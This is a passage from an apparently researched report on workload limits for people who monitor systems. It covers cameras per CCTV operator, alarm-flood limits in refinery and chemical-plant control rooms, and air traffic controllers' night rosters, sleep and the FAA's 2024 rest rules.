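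These percentages are upper limits, because an operator can look at an event without recognising it. If each glance at an event has a 50 percent chance of detecting it, an operator with 60 cameras detects a 30-second event about 31 percent of the time. An operator with 16 cameras glances at the same event two or three times and, if each glance is an independent chance, detects it about 79 percent of the time. Much of the benefit to an employer of assigning fewer cameras to each operator comes from these repeated glances.

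No operator sweeps perfectly for a whole shift. An operator alone with 60 cameras who followed one group for six minutes, as happened in Norris and Armstrong's study, would miss seven complete sweeps. Hegedűs and Tóth report that operators with many cameras commonly settle on a few familiar views and pay less attention to the rest. This can be sensible if trouble is more likely there. If an operator gives half of all glances to 10 of the 60 cameras, the chance of seeing a 5-second event rises to 35 percent on those 10 and falls to 7 percent on the other 50. But the choice of cameras should come from incident records, since habit and stereotypes about offenders can also determine where operators look.

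In this calculation, the operator needs 50 seconds to look at the 60 pictures whether they appear in groups or all at once, but the choice can matter in practice. Schreibers and colleagues report advice against automatic cycling because it prevents operators from noticing movement out of the corner of the eye. Cycling also makes them repeatedly work out which place they are looking at. However, putting all 60 pictures on the wall makes each one smaller, which reduces detection.

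SecuritySA's *Supporting human operations* recommends testing whether pictures are large enough by acting out the relevant incident in front of the camera and checking whether anyone can see it at the size shown on the control-room screen. If a manager who knows what is about to happen cannot see it, an operator is unlikely to.

### Choosing a ratio

An infographic on control-room design from CPNI, the British security advice body, also lists how often someone should monitor a feed as a factor to consider. Monitoring frequency is a better starting point than the number of screens, because to set it the employer has to decide which events the operator must catch.

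An operator who needs 0.83 seconds to understand each picture could cover 74 cameras and still have at least an even chance of looking at the right one during a 30-second event. If each picture takes 2.5 seconds, the limit is 26. The time needed to understand a picture therefore affects the limit far more than the differences between guidelines do. An employer can measure this time by asking operators to go through the real pictures and say what is happening in each. The same calculation works for anything a person checks in rotation, including logs from AI agents.

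Pikaar's staffing example shows why workload alone is not enough to decide how many operators are needed. One operator can handle four "hot spots" in a town centre by checking 30 images for each within a five-minute cycle. A new system with seven comparable hot spots would need 7/4, or 1.75, operators, which rounds up to two. But checking 120 images in five minutes leaves 2.5 seconds for each, and the operator would have only an 11 percent chance of looking at the right image during a 30-second event. An operator who keeps up with the work can therefore still miss most short incidents. Two operators might be enough to check for slow problems, such as a growing crowd, but they would not reliably catch street robberies.

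The ratio also depends on the operators' experience and local knowledge. Hegedűs and Tóth report that people who had done such work before performed better in the 1972 study. Keval and Sasse found that operators need good local knowledge to locate the right camera. Operators who leave take that knowledge with them, so a room with high turnover may need fewer cameras per person than one with a settled staff. Britain, unlike Hungary, licenses its operators after standard training, but they still have to learn the streets of the particular town they watch.

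### Other duties, breaks and twelve-hour shifts

Other duties also limit how much one person can watch. According to the trade outlet IFSEC Global, staff in Coventry's control room monitored more than 100 council cameras and handled social and intruder alarms. In South Lanarkshire, the control room for four towns' cameras was part of a call centre that also dealt with housing repairs at night and calls from sheltered housing.

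Extra work can relieve boredom, but it takes attention away from the screens. Pikaar advises that operators doing light monitoring can take on tasks that do not conflict with it or need their eyes, but that those doing detailed searches or safety-critical work should do nothing else. By this standard, an operator watching a quiet car park might answer an occasional telephone call, though Tickner and Poulton's results suggest that this would still reduce detection somewhat. An operator whose cameras need continuous attention should not also fill in repair forms on another screen.

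Recommendations differ on how long operators should watch. Pikaar allows up to three hours at a time for low-intensity monitoring, with a maximum of six hours a day. For intense or continuous monitoring, he recommends blocks of 20 to 30 minutes separated by five-minute breaks, taken away from the CCTV monitors and without email or games. Telephone calls, paperwork and conversation at the workstation can also give operators a rest from watching. Hegedűs and Tóth give a maximum of one hour. Schreibers and colleagues cite a rule of five to ten minutes off after 50 to 60 minutes, but suspect that it comes from general health rules for screen work.

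Under the recommended six-hour limit, watching a set of cameras around the clock takes at least four people a day, whether their shifts last eight hours or twelve. On twelve-hour shifts, each person would spend half the shift on other work. If only two people covered the day, each watching for a full twelve-hour shift, they would both work at double the limit. Breaks increase the number of people needed during intense periods. If operators watch for 20 minutes and then take five off, each watches for 48 minutes an hour, so covering one position without gaps takes 1.25 people.

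Twelve-hour shifts are common. SecurityWorldMarket's *12 hour monitoring shifts may compromise security* (2019) quotes a warning from CPNI's guide to CCTV control rooms that they may carry a greater risk to health and performance than eight-hour shifts. The risks listed in the guide include fatigue, stress, errors and accidents. The warning is cautiously worded and concerns shift work in general, so an employer cannot use it to estimate how many more incidents a CCTV operator misses in the last four hours of a twelve-hour shift.

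Kerry Jones, a director of the monitoring firm Professional Surveillance Management, makes much stronger claims in the same article. She says that fatigue sets in between the ninth and twelfth hours, and that her firm, which mostly uses shifts of seven or eight hours, has never missed a criminal incident. The claim of a perfect record is unreliable, because a firm learns of a missed incident only if someone else discovers it, and this firm was advertising its shorter shifts as an advantage over competitors.

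Even an honest comparison of the two rosters would be hard to interpret. Four twelve-hour shifts followed by four days off average 42 hours a week, while four eight-hour shifts followed by three or four days off average 28 to 32. If operators on the second roster are less tired, the reason could be shorter shifts or fewer hours overall. To test shift length, an employer should keep weekly hours and the share of night work the same. Planted tests could then show a decline in performance that a tired operator does not notice.

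### What is known about strain

There is much better evidence on how well CCTV operators detect events than on how the work affects their health. Schreibers and colleagues conclude from limited evidence that surveillance is a high-workload task. They describe laboratory experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people watched videos of someone grasping an object and had to detect the rare threatening cases. As time went on, the participants detected fewer threats and rated the work as more demanding, even though nothing more was happening. But these were short experiments, and a rise in rated workload during one session doesn't show that operators burn out after a year.

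People can also find a high ratio acceptable. In an experiment by Weitenberg that the review describes, people supervised 12 images on three monitors for short, very intense periods and found the workload intense but acceptable. An additional monitor for new incidents made them more comfortable but didn't improve their performance. An employer therefore needs to measure comfort and detection separately.

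Distressing footage is a separate source of strain, and reducing the number of screens may do little about it. The operators in *Life through a Lens* used informal rituals to soften its effects. Crowded rooms could add to the distress if operators move to another camera before help arrives, as they did in Dubbeld's study, because they may never find out what happened to the victim of an assault, for instance. Employers could, at little cost, tell operators the outcome and let them leave the screens after a serious incident, though it is uncertain whether this reduces lasting distress.

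Some councils run their own CCTV rooms, and Sefton set up an in-house security company to do this. Other organisations buy monitoring from specialist firms. If contract operators prove more exhausted than council staff, the employer should compare the two groups' pay, hours and number of cameras per operator before blaming the contract or the watching.

### When software raises the alarm

Video analytics software searches the pictures for events such as a person crossing a fence, and alerts the operator when it finds one. Pikaar distinguishes watching without a trigger, where the operator scans for something unusual, from work that begins with a signal such as a call or an alarm. He argues that there is no monitoring task when there is a trigger. The operator starts by checking what the signal was about.

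Alert software should help most with short events. Suppose it flags 80 percent of the incidents it is designed to find, whatever their length. On 60 cameras, a perfect sweep would catch only 12 percent of 5-second events, so even an operator who has stopped scanning would do much better with the software. For 30-second events, an operator who keeps scanning could raise the total to about 92 percent, provided that the operator's misses are unrelated to the software's. An operator who relies on alerts alone would catch 80 percent of these events, but none of the kinds the software does not look for, compared with 62 percent for a perfect sweep.

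Schreibers and colleagues cite the US Federal Highway Administration's warning that installing automatic incident detection does not guarantee that operators will use it. Experiments suggested that operators with such tools can compensate for slow alerts and a low hit rate. But they can do so only if they still have the time and a reason to scan the screens themselves.

False alerts determine what the new job is like. If each of 60 cameras produces one false alert an hour and each alert takes a minute to check, checking them takes up the operator's whole hour. Pikaar recommends planning work for only 80 percent of an operator's time, which would allow 48 such alerts. If real incidents occurred about 1.5 times an hour, the rate of episodes in the control rooms Norris and Armstrong studied, the software would flag about 1.2 of them an hour among 60 false alerts, so only one alert in 51 would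 be real. An operator could easily learn to dismiss alerts without looking.

If each camera instead produces one false alert a day, the operator gets fewer than four alerts an hour, and about a third are real. The alerts are now worth checking, but checking them takes less than four minutes of each hour. If the employer has also told the operator to stop scanning, the operator has nothing to do for the rest of the hour and is left with the boredom that the software was meant to relieve. An employer who adds cameras until the alerts fill the shift risks the opposite problem, an alarm flood. The process industries have the most experience with limits on alarm rates.

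Keeping screens blank until an alert arrives directs operators' attention to the right picture. But Schreibers and colleagues report that operators found blank screens beside the main one distracting and uncomfortable, and recommend moving those screens to the edge of the operator's view.

It is still unclear whether automated video analysis eases the strain on operators. Schreibers and colleagues left it out of their project, and Pikaar lacked the money to include it. Hegedűs and Tóth argue that live watching without such software places the heaviest burden on operators. This is plausible, but making the search easier may not make the job less exhausting. An employer can find out by introducing the software at some workstations before others and rotating the same operators between them. Planted incidents should include some that the software cannot recognise. If operators catch fewer of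 those with the software than without it, they have stopped watching, and the employer must either give them time to scan the screens or accept that nobody is looking for unexpected incidents.

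## Quiet shifts and alarm floods in process-industry control rooms

Operators in refineries, chemical plants and power stations have worked with automatic alarms for decades, so their experience shows what can happen to a watching job when software takes over the search for problems. They have little to do for most of a shift, but if a compressor fails, they may get more alarms within a minute than they can read. An employer deciding how many alarms one person should handle has to plan for both situations.

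### Two jobs in one shift

An operator's task depends on the state of the plant. *The Alarm System from the Operator's Perspective* (Mattiasson, 1999) describes the job at Scanraff, a Swedish oil refinery. When the plant is running steadily, the operator's task is to push the process towards its limits without making the product better than it needs to be. After a small upset, the task is to return the process to normal. After a large one, it is to reach the nearest safe state or, if disaster threatens, to shut the plant down and limit the damage.

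Operators also have much more to do during upsets. In a randomly chosen week of normal running at Scanraff, they took an average of 3.1 actions an hour through the control system, or one every 19 minutes. During upsets they took 52.8 an hour, on top of radio and telephone calls.

Mattiasson gives the example of a compressor trip (an automatic shutdown), which he does not consider a major upset. The safety system then correctly shut down a heater and a feed pump. The operator needed to know that both had stopped and why the compressor had tripped, but the alarm system produced 392 alarms in an hour and a half, starting at one every two seconds. One alarm, for the sample flow to a sulphur analyser, went off 118 times. The operator acknowledged alarms 204 times and took 79 actions, about twice the theoretical minimum of 39.

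Those 79 actions come to 52.7 an hour, almost exactly the average for upsets, so the average may be based largely on this one event. Even so, the difference from normal running is so large that only very different figures for other upsets would remove it.

Automation contributes to both quiet shifts and alarm floods. When the plant is running steadily, control software makes many of the adjustments. During an upset, according to Mattiasson, the advanced control drops out, and flow and level readings can become unreliable as pressure and temperature fall. The alarm limits stay where engineers set them for normal running, so one failure can set off alarms on all the equipment connected to it. Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm* describes a typical offshore platform control system that had more than 10,000 alarms.

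### The limits on alarm rates

The best-known limits come from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body. EEMUA published the first edition in 1999 and the fourth, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024. The table below combines the 1999 limits, as reproduced by Reising and Montgomery (2005). Their paper, *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, added the labels for 2 to 5 alarms in steady running and for 10 to 20 after an upset, because the guide had none for those ranges.

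| Alarms in 10 minutes | As an average in steady running | In the first 10 minutes after a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly too demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely too demanding | Should be manageable, unless several need a complex response |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
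| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Excessive; the operator will very likely stop using the alarm system |

The recommended limits are an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady running, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, draws on EEMUA's guide and the American standard ISA-18.2 in its guidance. It gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. If successive ten-minute periods bring 12, 8, 6 and 4 alarms, the flood lasts for the first three.

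The upset limit is close to the most one person can handle. Reising and two other colleagues had analysed video of operators responding to simulated upsets, and estimated that each alarm takes about 49 seconds to deal with. If operators should be busy no more than 80 percent of the time, the ceiling Pikaar also uses, each alarm needs about one minute, so ten alarms in ten minutes take up all the time an operator can safely give them.

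Companies in Reising and Montgomery's study complained that the limits ignore how large, complex or automated a plant is. This objection is stronger against the steady limit than against the upset limit, which depends mainly on how fast a person can work.

### Why a shift average misleads

Suppose an operator gets 48 alarms in an eight-hour shift, an average of one per ten minutes, which is right at the steady limit. If 30 of them arrive within the same ten minutes and each takes a minute to handle, the operator will have dealt with ten by the end of that time, and 20 will be waiting. The other 18 arrive about 26 minutes apart and occupy 4 percent of the remaining time. The average load looks reasonable, but the operator has either far too much or very little to do throughout the shift.

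The trade magazine Chemical Engineering therefore recommends plotting alarm rates on a graph. *Alarm Management by Numbers*, an article from the control-system maker Emerson, sets a target for the average and another for floods, which is that fewer than 1 percent of ten-minute periods should have more than ten alarms. The shift in the example misses this target because one of its 48 periods, or 2.1 percent, is over the threshold. But over a 30-day month, the same target would allow 43 such periods, or more than seven hours. An employer should also record the number of alarms in the worst ten minutes and the length of each flood. Chemical Engineering reports that peaks above 250 alarms in ten minutes are common in poor systems.

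The way the software divides up time can also hide a flood. If 18 alarms arrive between 2:05 and 2:15, with nine on each side of 2:10, a report that uses fixed ten-minute periods won't show the flood, but one that uses a moving ten-minute window will.

### Milford Haven and the state of the industry

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. The regulator's investigation summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several failures. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The displays gave no overview of the process. The plant had been modified without an assessment of the possible consequences, and staff tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut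 it down. The summary also concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

The alarms did not cause the valve fault, but constant alarms leave an operator little time to compare an indicator with other readings and discover that it is wrong. The five hours also show why a limit that covers only the first ten minutes is weak. An operator could fall behind early and never catch up. Fewer alarms might have helped at Milford Haven, as might an overview display and a firm rule on when to shut the unit down.

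According to the recommendations in HSE's full report, quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, plants should limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and make safety-critical ones easy to distinguish. The ultimate safety of the plant should not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm.

Bransby and Jenkinson surveyed for HSE how plants designed and managed their alarm systems (*Alarm management in the chemical and power industries*, 1997). According to Human Factors 101, the resulting HSE report concluded that the kinds of problems found at Texaco in Milford Haven were widespread and preventable. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) adds that poor alarm systems can cause operators to miss critical events, and had contributed to several major accidents.

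Later papers disagree about the average alarm rate at the time. Reising and Montgomery give an average of five alarms per ten minutes for the HSE study that led to EEMUA's guide. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) cites Bransby and Jenkinson, along with EEMUA, for an industry average of two to four. Both figures are at least twice the limit of one.

Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. About a third met the steady limit, and about a quarter more were in the "manageable" range. Performance in upsets was much worse. Only two consoles came close to the upset limit, and 24 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms.

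The monthly averages include upsets, which makes steady running look worse than it was. But companies had data more readily available for their better consoles, which makes the industry look better than it was. The two best consoles may have had no serious upset during the study.

### What is known about operators' strain

There is much less evidence on how these extremes affect operators' health. Mattiasson counted actions, Reising and Montgomery counted alarms, and Atkinson asked operators how useful the alarms were. None of them measured fatigue, stress or burnout. Mattiasson expects a better alarm system to reduce operators' stress, which is plausible, but he does not test it. Few field studies appear to measure both alarm load and strain in the same operators.

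The fatigue measurements at the Paks nuclear plant covered only nine shifts, too few to reveal burnout. Nothing went seriously wrong on those shifts, so the measurements provide no evidence about alarm floods.

It is therefore unclear whether the quiet hours or the floods do more harm. An operator who has one 90-minute upset a month spends about 1 percent of working hours in upsets. This operator should be fine if exhaustion comes from the total amount of work, but if it comes from staying alert for the next upset, even a month without one could be tiring. A yearly burnout survey could not distinguish these explanations.

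An employer could learn more by asking operators to rate their exhaustion at the end of every shift and comparing the ratings with the alarm log. It should compare each operator's shifts with and without a flood, at the same time of day and the same point in the roster. The questionnaire should have separate questions about the quietest hour and the busiest ten minutes, because a question about "usual" workload hides the difference between them, as an average alarm rate does.

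### Removing alarms

The remedy with the best evidence is removing unnecessary alarms. Plants do this by reviewing every alarm to decide whether it is needed and how to set it, which the industry calls rationalisation, and by regularly repairing or removing the few alarms that go off most often.

Reising and Montgomery describe one site that cut its average alarm rate by nearly 40 percent through a single review of its most troublesome alarms, mainly duplicates and alarms for unimportant status changes. A second site still had high rates after ten years of rationalisation, but cut them by about 75 percent in six months once it began dealing routinely with its most frequent alarms. A third used both methods and, in its third year of monthly checks, its operators got about 6 percent as many alarms as at the start, even though the site had added equipment and set up more alarms. The number of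 alarms set up is therefore a poor guide to how many an operator will get.

These are success stories that companies volunteered, without comparison sites. A statistical analysis of the consoles gives some further support. Consoles with more rationalisation and more frequent checks on the worst alarms tended to have lower alarm rates. Those where staff checked the average rate more often had higher rates, perhaps because plants with a problem monitor it more closely, but checking the rate does not reduce it by itself. The analysis explained only about half of the variation between consoles.

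Removing the most frequent alarms does less to prevent floods. The second site still had high alarm rates after major upsets. In the Scanraff compressor trip, removing the sulphur analyser's alarm would have left 274 others over an hour and a half, or about 30 every ten minutes. Mattiasson estimates that 75 to 80 alarms would have been reasonable. To get that low, the system would have to detect the trip and suppress the alarms that inevitably follow. Even 80 alarms would average almost nine every ten minutes, so if most came early, the first ten minutes would still exceed the upset limit.

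Fewer alarms also mean quieter shifts. At 49 seconds each, five alarms per ten minutes occupy about 40 percent of an operator's time, and one occupies about 8 percent. A plant that removes alarms should therefore expect more underload and plan for it. It should not keep useless alarms to relieve boredom, because operators may learn to ignore the useful ones as well. Offshore Engineer describes operators who acknowledge alarms without looking at them during alarm floods.

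### Setting priorities

Alarm priorities are meant to help operators choose among alarms that arrive together. Emerson suggests that about 80 percent of the alarms operators receive should be low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. If those proportions held during a flood of 100 alarms, only five would be high priority, which one person could handle. But a plant can meet the target over a month and still have a much higher proportion of high-priority alarms during an upset, so it should check the proportions during floods separately.

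Mattiasson warns against hiding everything except emergencies, because a lesser alarm can become an emergency if nobody deals with it. The operator also has to sort the list just when the process most needs attention. It is probably safer to keep a small group of safety-critical alarms permanently visible in their own part of the display, because this requires no action from the operator.

It is not clear how much alarm priorities help. Reising and Montgomery tested whether the share of alarms at each priority was related to the alarm rate, and none of the shares remained in their final analysis. But priorities are supposed to change which alarm the operator answers first, and the alarm rate doesn't measure that. A simulator test could measure it by comparing how long operators take to respond to the most urgent alarm with and without priorities.

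Several operators should help decide which alarms to keep and how to rank them, because one person's judgement is unreliable. Bransby and Jenkinson's report for HSE included a questionnaire, later adopted in EEMUA's guide, in which operators sort alarms into five categories, from those that need action to nuisances. Atkinson tested the questionnaire with 13 operators, who rated the same 28 alarms in a realistic simulator. Their agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 0 means no reliability and 1 is perfect, and it was 0.196 in a second exercise with six operators. Even tentative conclusions require about 0.67. All 13 operators agreed that one particular alarm needed action, but they spread another over four categories, from needing action to being of little use. Scores on this scale also fall when most alarms get similar ratings, so they may understate how much operators agree.

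### Useful work for quiet hours

The Paks operators' own off-task activity seemed to relieve underload, and other duties may do the same. But telephone calls disrupted the people watching CCTV monitors in Tickner and Poulton's experiment.

The difference may be partly due to how each watcher finds out that something is wrong. A CCTV operator without alert software misses whatever happens while looking away, but an alarm can alert a plant operator who is busy with something else. Extra work should therefore interfere less with a plant operator's monitoring. It still interferes, because a good operator notices slow changes before they reach an alarm limit, and someone absorbed in paperwork may not.

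The best duties for a quiet shift probably keep the operator's attention on the plant. Operators could investigate the alarms that went off most in the past week, which would also help to eliminate those alarms. They could check doubtful instruments against related readings, which might reveal a valve that is shut when its indicator shows it open. They could talk through a major accident scenario with a colleague. Under HSE's staffing method, a good training programme includes regular practice of this kind, at a desk or in a simulator.

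Operators must be able to drop any extra duties immediately and leave them unfinished without harm. This rules out jobs away from the control room and forms that someone needs by the end of the shift. If managers fill every quiet hour with compulsory tasks, they may replace boredom with time pressure. Extra duties also cannot make up for lost sleep, which has to be addressed through the roster.

None of this evidence comes from a field trial that gave duties to some plant operators and not to others. An employer could run one by alternating weeks with and without the duties. Operators would rate their boredom and fatigue after each shift, and trainers would introduce test alarms and slow changes that trigger no alarm. If operators responded to the alarms just as quickly in weeks with the duties but missed more of the slow changes, the duties would be taking too much attention from the plant.

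### A minimum crew for an upset

An operator who takes only three actions an hour may still be unable to run several units, because one upset can take up all of that person's time, and a power failure or a storm may affect several units at once. The employer should set the crew size by the worst upset the crew must handle, and accept that it will be underemployed on most shifts.

Adding operators cannot compensate for a bad alarm system. If each alarm takes a minute, two operators who divide the work perfectly can handle 20 in ten minutes. A hundred alarms in that time would require ten operators, who would also have to coordinate with one another. A second operator is more useful for answering calls and checking whether the first has misunderstood the situation.

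Help also has to arrive quickly. The Scanraff trip produced about 30 alarms in its first minute, which is half an hour's work for one person. A colleague who arrives ten minutes later will find the operator far behind. The helper must also know the job, and under HSE's method, anyone who covers for control-room operators should spend a minimum time in the control room each month. Moving several control rooms into one central room puts more colleagues nearby, but HSE warns that communication often gets worse and that operators can lose their hands-on overview of the plant.

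According to Atkinson, many gas alarms went off at once on the bridge of the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform in 2010 and overwhelmed the operator on duty, who had 18 months' experience. Eleven people died in the explosion and fire. The case is a reason to rehearse such an event with the people who will be on duty, though it does not show that a larger crew would have prevented the deaths.

HSE's *Control systems* gives one in ten as a typical assumption for the chance that an operator fails to take the correct action when needed, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the chance may fall to one in a hundred at best. Atkinson notes that safety studies often use the one-in-ten figure without evidence that it applies to the plant being studied. The figure is probably too optimistic during an alarm flood. If a one-in-ten chance of failure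 would be unacceptable, the plant needs an automatic shutdown.

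## Night shifts, low traffic and breaks in air traffic control

Extra duties cannot replace lost sleep, so an employer has to plan working hours separately from workload. US air traffic control has an unusually long public record on working hours and sleep. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staffs 313 facilities with more than 13,000 controllers, and its researchers have studied controllers' sleep since the 1990s. For decades, facilities usually covered nights with a roster that left controllers about three hours' sleep before the night shift.

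### Five shifts in four days

The roster, called the 2-2-1 or "rattler", has two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and a night shift, with an earlier start at each change of shift. The times below are based on an example in the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025). The sleep figures come from logs that 95 volunteers at the Miami control centre kept for a 1995 study, which the FAA's *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations* (2024) summarises.

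| Day | Shift | Time off before it | Average sleep before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:30 pm to 9:30 pm | About 78 hours | About 8 hours |
| 2 | 1:30 pm to 9:30 pm | 16 hours | About 8 hours |
| 3 | 7 am to 3 pm | 9.5 hours | About 5 hours |
| 4 | 7 am to 3 pm | 16 hours | About 5 hours |
| 4 to 5 | 11 pm to 7 am | 8 hours | 2.4 hours |

This adds up to about 28 hours of sleep, compared with 40 at eight hours a night. A controller who gets up at 5:30 on the fourth morning and finishes work at 7 the next morning has slept for 2.4 of the last 25.5 hours.

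Short gaps between shifts explain only part of the lost sleep. The second morning shift follows 16 hours off, yet controllers averaged only about five hours' sleep before morning shifts. To sleep longer before an early start, they would have to go to bed at eight or nine in the evening, when most people find it hard to fall asleep. Lengthening the gaps but keeping the 7 am start would therefore probably restore only some of the lost sleep.

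Two later surveys gave similar results for the night shift. Controllers reported sleeping an average of 3.5 hours before it in an FAA survey of 1999–2000 and 3.25 hours in a NASA study of 2012. The standard deviation in the NASA study was 2.1 hours, so a sizeable minority probably slept about an hour or less.

The 2-2-1 roster has the advantage of giving controllers more than three days off in a row and spreading night work across the staff, so nobody has to work nights permanently. Official reports have often called it popular, but in the FAA survey controllers most often said they would prefer to stay on the same shift for weeks or months. Those on the 2-2-1 complained most about the quick turnarounds. These answers are now 25 years old, so an employer should ask its own staff.

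Several FAA experiments found the 2-2-1 no worse than other rosters, and sometimes better. But one compared it with five night shifts in a row, and others with forward-rotating shifts of eight or ten hours. The 2024 report that three fatigue scientists wrote for the FAA objects that those alternatives would also exhaust people. I think that is right, but while the evidence shows that an eight-hour gap before a night shift is harmful, it does not show which roster would be best with the same staff.

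### Asleep on duty

In 2011, several US controllers fell asleep while working alone at night, one of them in the tower at Washington's Reagan National airport. The FAA ended most night shifts with a single controller and required nine hours off before a day shift. It kept the minimum gap before a night shift at eight hours, although controllers slept least in that gap.

In the NASA study, 61 percent of controllers, and 70 percent of those who regularly worked nights, said they had caught themselves about to doze off at work in the past year. The problem was widespread, but these figures don't measure how often it happened, because someone who nearly dozed off once in 50 night shifts would also have answered yes. In a survey of 210 controllers in 2000, 55 percent said they felt tired or sleepy at work at least two or three times a week.

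About 18 percent of the controllers in the NASA study reported an operational event, such as an error, in the past year. Of these, 56 percent, or about one in ten of all the controllers, thought that fatigue had contributed. People cannot reliably tell why they made a mistake, so this is weaker evidence than the sleep logs.

The journey home is also dangerous. In the 1999–2000 survey, 36 percent of controllers on the 2-2-1 schedule with nights said they had fallen asleep at the wheel while driving to or from a night shift, most often on the way home. An employer who judges a night roster only by errors at the screen will miss this risk.

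### The new rest rules

In December 2023, after a series of near misses and newspaper reports about exhausted controllers, the head of the FAA commissioned the panel of fatigue scientists. The panel analysed work records for the first ten weeks of 2024 and found that the 2-2-1 schedule was still common. In January, 69 percent of night shifts began on the same day the controller had finished a day shift.

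Over the ten weeks, 99.6 percent of same-day night shifts followed at least eight hours off, as the rules required. Better enforcement would have done little for the typical tired controller, because the roster that caused the tiredness was legal.

In April 2024, the FAA (2024) ordered at least 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a night shift. The FAA later announced an agreement with the controllers' union that added 12 hours off after a night shift and limits on consecutive overtime assignments. These rules took effect in January 2025.

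The 12-hour rule makes the old roster impractical. A controller who finishes a day shift at 3 pm cannot start a night shift before 3 am. To start at 11 pm, the controller would have to finish by 11 am, which means beginning an eight-hour day shift at 3 am. The FAA and the union planned to eliminate the roster in 2026. The 10-hour rule changes much less. After an evening shift that ends at 9:30 pm, the next morning shift only has to move from 7 am to 7:30 am.

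Three sets of data support the 12-hour rule by showing how little controllers slept with eight hours off. It is less certain how much more they sleep with 12, because much of the extra time falls during the day, when sleeping is harder. An employer who adopts the rule should ask staff to keep sleep logs for a few weeks before and after the change.

Scheduling software also has to enforce the rules. The National Academies report that the FAA found more than 4,000 violations of its fatigue rules in the schedules published for 2024, and that the scheduling program most facilities used did little to prevent them. It is unclear how many were due to the program and how many to a lack of staff. One of the worst cases was a controller who worked every day for ten weeks, nearly always at night, according to records that the National Academies panel says need checking.

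### Low traffic and one person at the screen

Most US facilities have much less traffic between about 11 pm and 6 am, so they combine positions and give one controller a larger area. This reduces the number of night shifts but leaves the controller with little to do when staying awake is hardest. The FAA panel warns that too little work can reveal sleepiness that a busy controller would not notice, and lead to lapses of attention or involuntary sleep. The panel bases this warning on general fatigue research, so the size of the effect on controllers' errors at night is uncertain.

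Nationally, incidents in which aircraft came closer than the standard allows fell from 10.3 per million flights handled in 2017–19 to 8.6 in 2023, although facilities were short of staff. But these figures cannot show whether errors are more likely at night, because most flights operate by day. If night flights made up 5 percent of traffic and 8 percent of errors, the error rate per flight would be about 65 percent higher at night than by day, yet 92 percent of errors would still happen in the daytime. Anyone auditing a monitoring post should therefore divide errors by the number of events at each time of day.

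The ban on single-controller shifts protects less than it seems to. Two controllers must be on duty, but after the first 90 minutes of the night or 1:30 am, whichever is later, one may take over all the positions while the other rests. The resting controller can return in an emergency, a backup that a sole watchkeeper on a ship cannot count on, but someone has to notice the emergency first.

Some procedures also remove checks at night. A controller who passes an aircraft to a neighbouring area normally waits for the next controller to acknowledge the handover. Facilities can suspend this step between midnight and 5 am if a single controller is working and traffic increases. This saves effort but removes a chance to catch a mistake when mistakes are most likely. An employer should look for similar night-time shortcuts in its own procedures.

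### How long to watch and whether to sleep

US controllers nominally work at a position for up to two hours before a break. The vigilance decrement justifies some limit, but not two hours in particular, since most of the decrement in the laboratory comes within the first half-hour. People in those experiments only wait for a signal, whereas controllers also talk to pilots and plan routes, which may keep them alert on a busy shift. A quiet night is closer to the laboratory task. The panel recommends finding out whether the limit should vary with the time of day and the type of facility.

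Other systems fix a ratio of working time to breaks. European Union rules, for example, require air traffic providers to specify one in their rosters. A ratio guarantees a certain amount of rest but doesn't limit the length of a stint. Two hours of work followed by 30 minutes off has the same ratio as 20 minutes followed by five, the pattern Pikaar recommends for intense CCTV monitoring. A break rule should therefore set the maximum stint as well as the ratio. Both patterns require 1.25 people per position, so an employer can compare different stint lengths at the same ratio without hiring anyone.

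Night breaks in the United States are longer and less regulated. The FAA allows "recuperative rest" during a night shift but sets no minimum or maximum length, and controllers often arrange the breaks among themselves. Its rules prohibit sleep during any period when a controller has assigned duties. The panel thinks this wording may discourage controllers from sleeping on breaks, and recommends clarifying it. Sleep restores alertness better than caffeine or activity, and decades of research support planned rest at night.

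However, a sleeping colleague is a poor emergency backup, because a controller may have to return from a break at short notice and people perform worse for a while after waking. A break needs to include time to fall asleep and time to recover afterwards. If a monitoring post requires action within seconds, the employer should not count a sleeping person as part of the crew.

In 2010, a working group recommended night breaks of 2.5 hours. With two people on duty, this conflicts with the two-hour limit, because one has to watch alone for 2.5 hours while the other rests. Shortening each break to two hours would leave perhaps an hour and a half for sleep. With three people, two can relieve each other while the third rests, and each can have the full 2.5 hours within an eight-hour shift. An employer who wants both planned naps and short stints therefore needs at least three people at night, even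 if one could handle the workload.

A third person also covers absences. If one of two controllers calls in sick and no replacement comes, the other gets no break and may feel unable to report being too tired to work. The panel suggests extending an earlier shift, keeping staff in reserve or temporarily closing some airspace so that a controller working alone can rest. In other monitoring jobs, the equivalent of closing airspace is pausing the process being monitored.

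### Three years of controllers' health

Sleep loss affects the same night's work, but an employer also needs to know whether the job damages health over the years. *Air Traffic Controller Health Change Study* (Rose, Jenkins and Hurst, 1978) followed 416 male controllers in New York and New England for three years. The men had up to five medical and psychiatric examinations and filled in monthly health checklists. Researchers also measured their blood pressure, hormones and workload while they controlled traffic. About 80 percent of the invited controllers volunteered, and 93 percent of the participants returned for a final examination.

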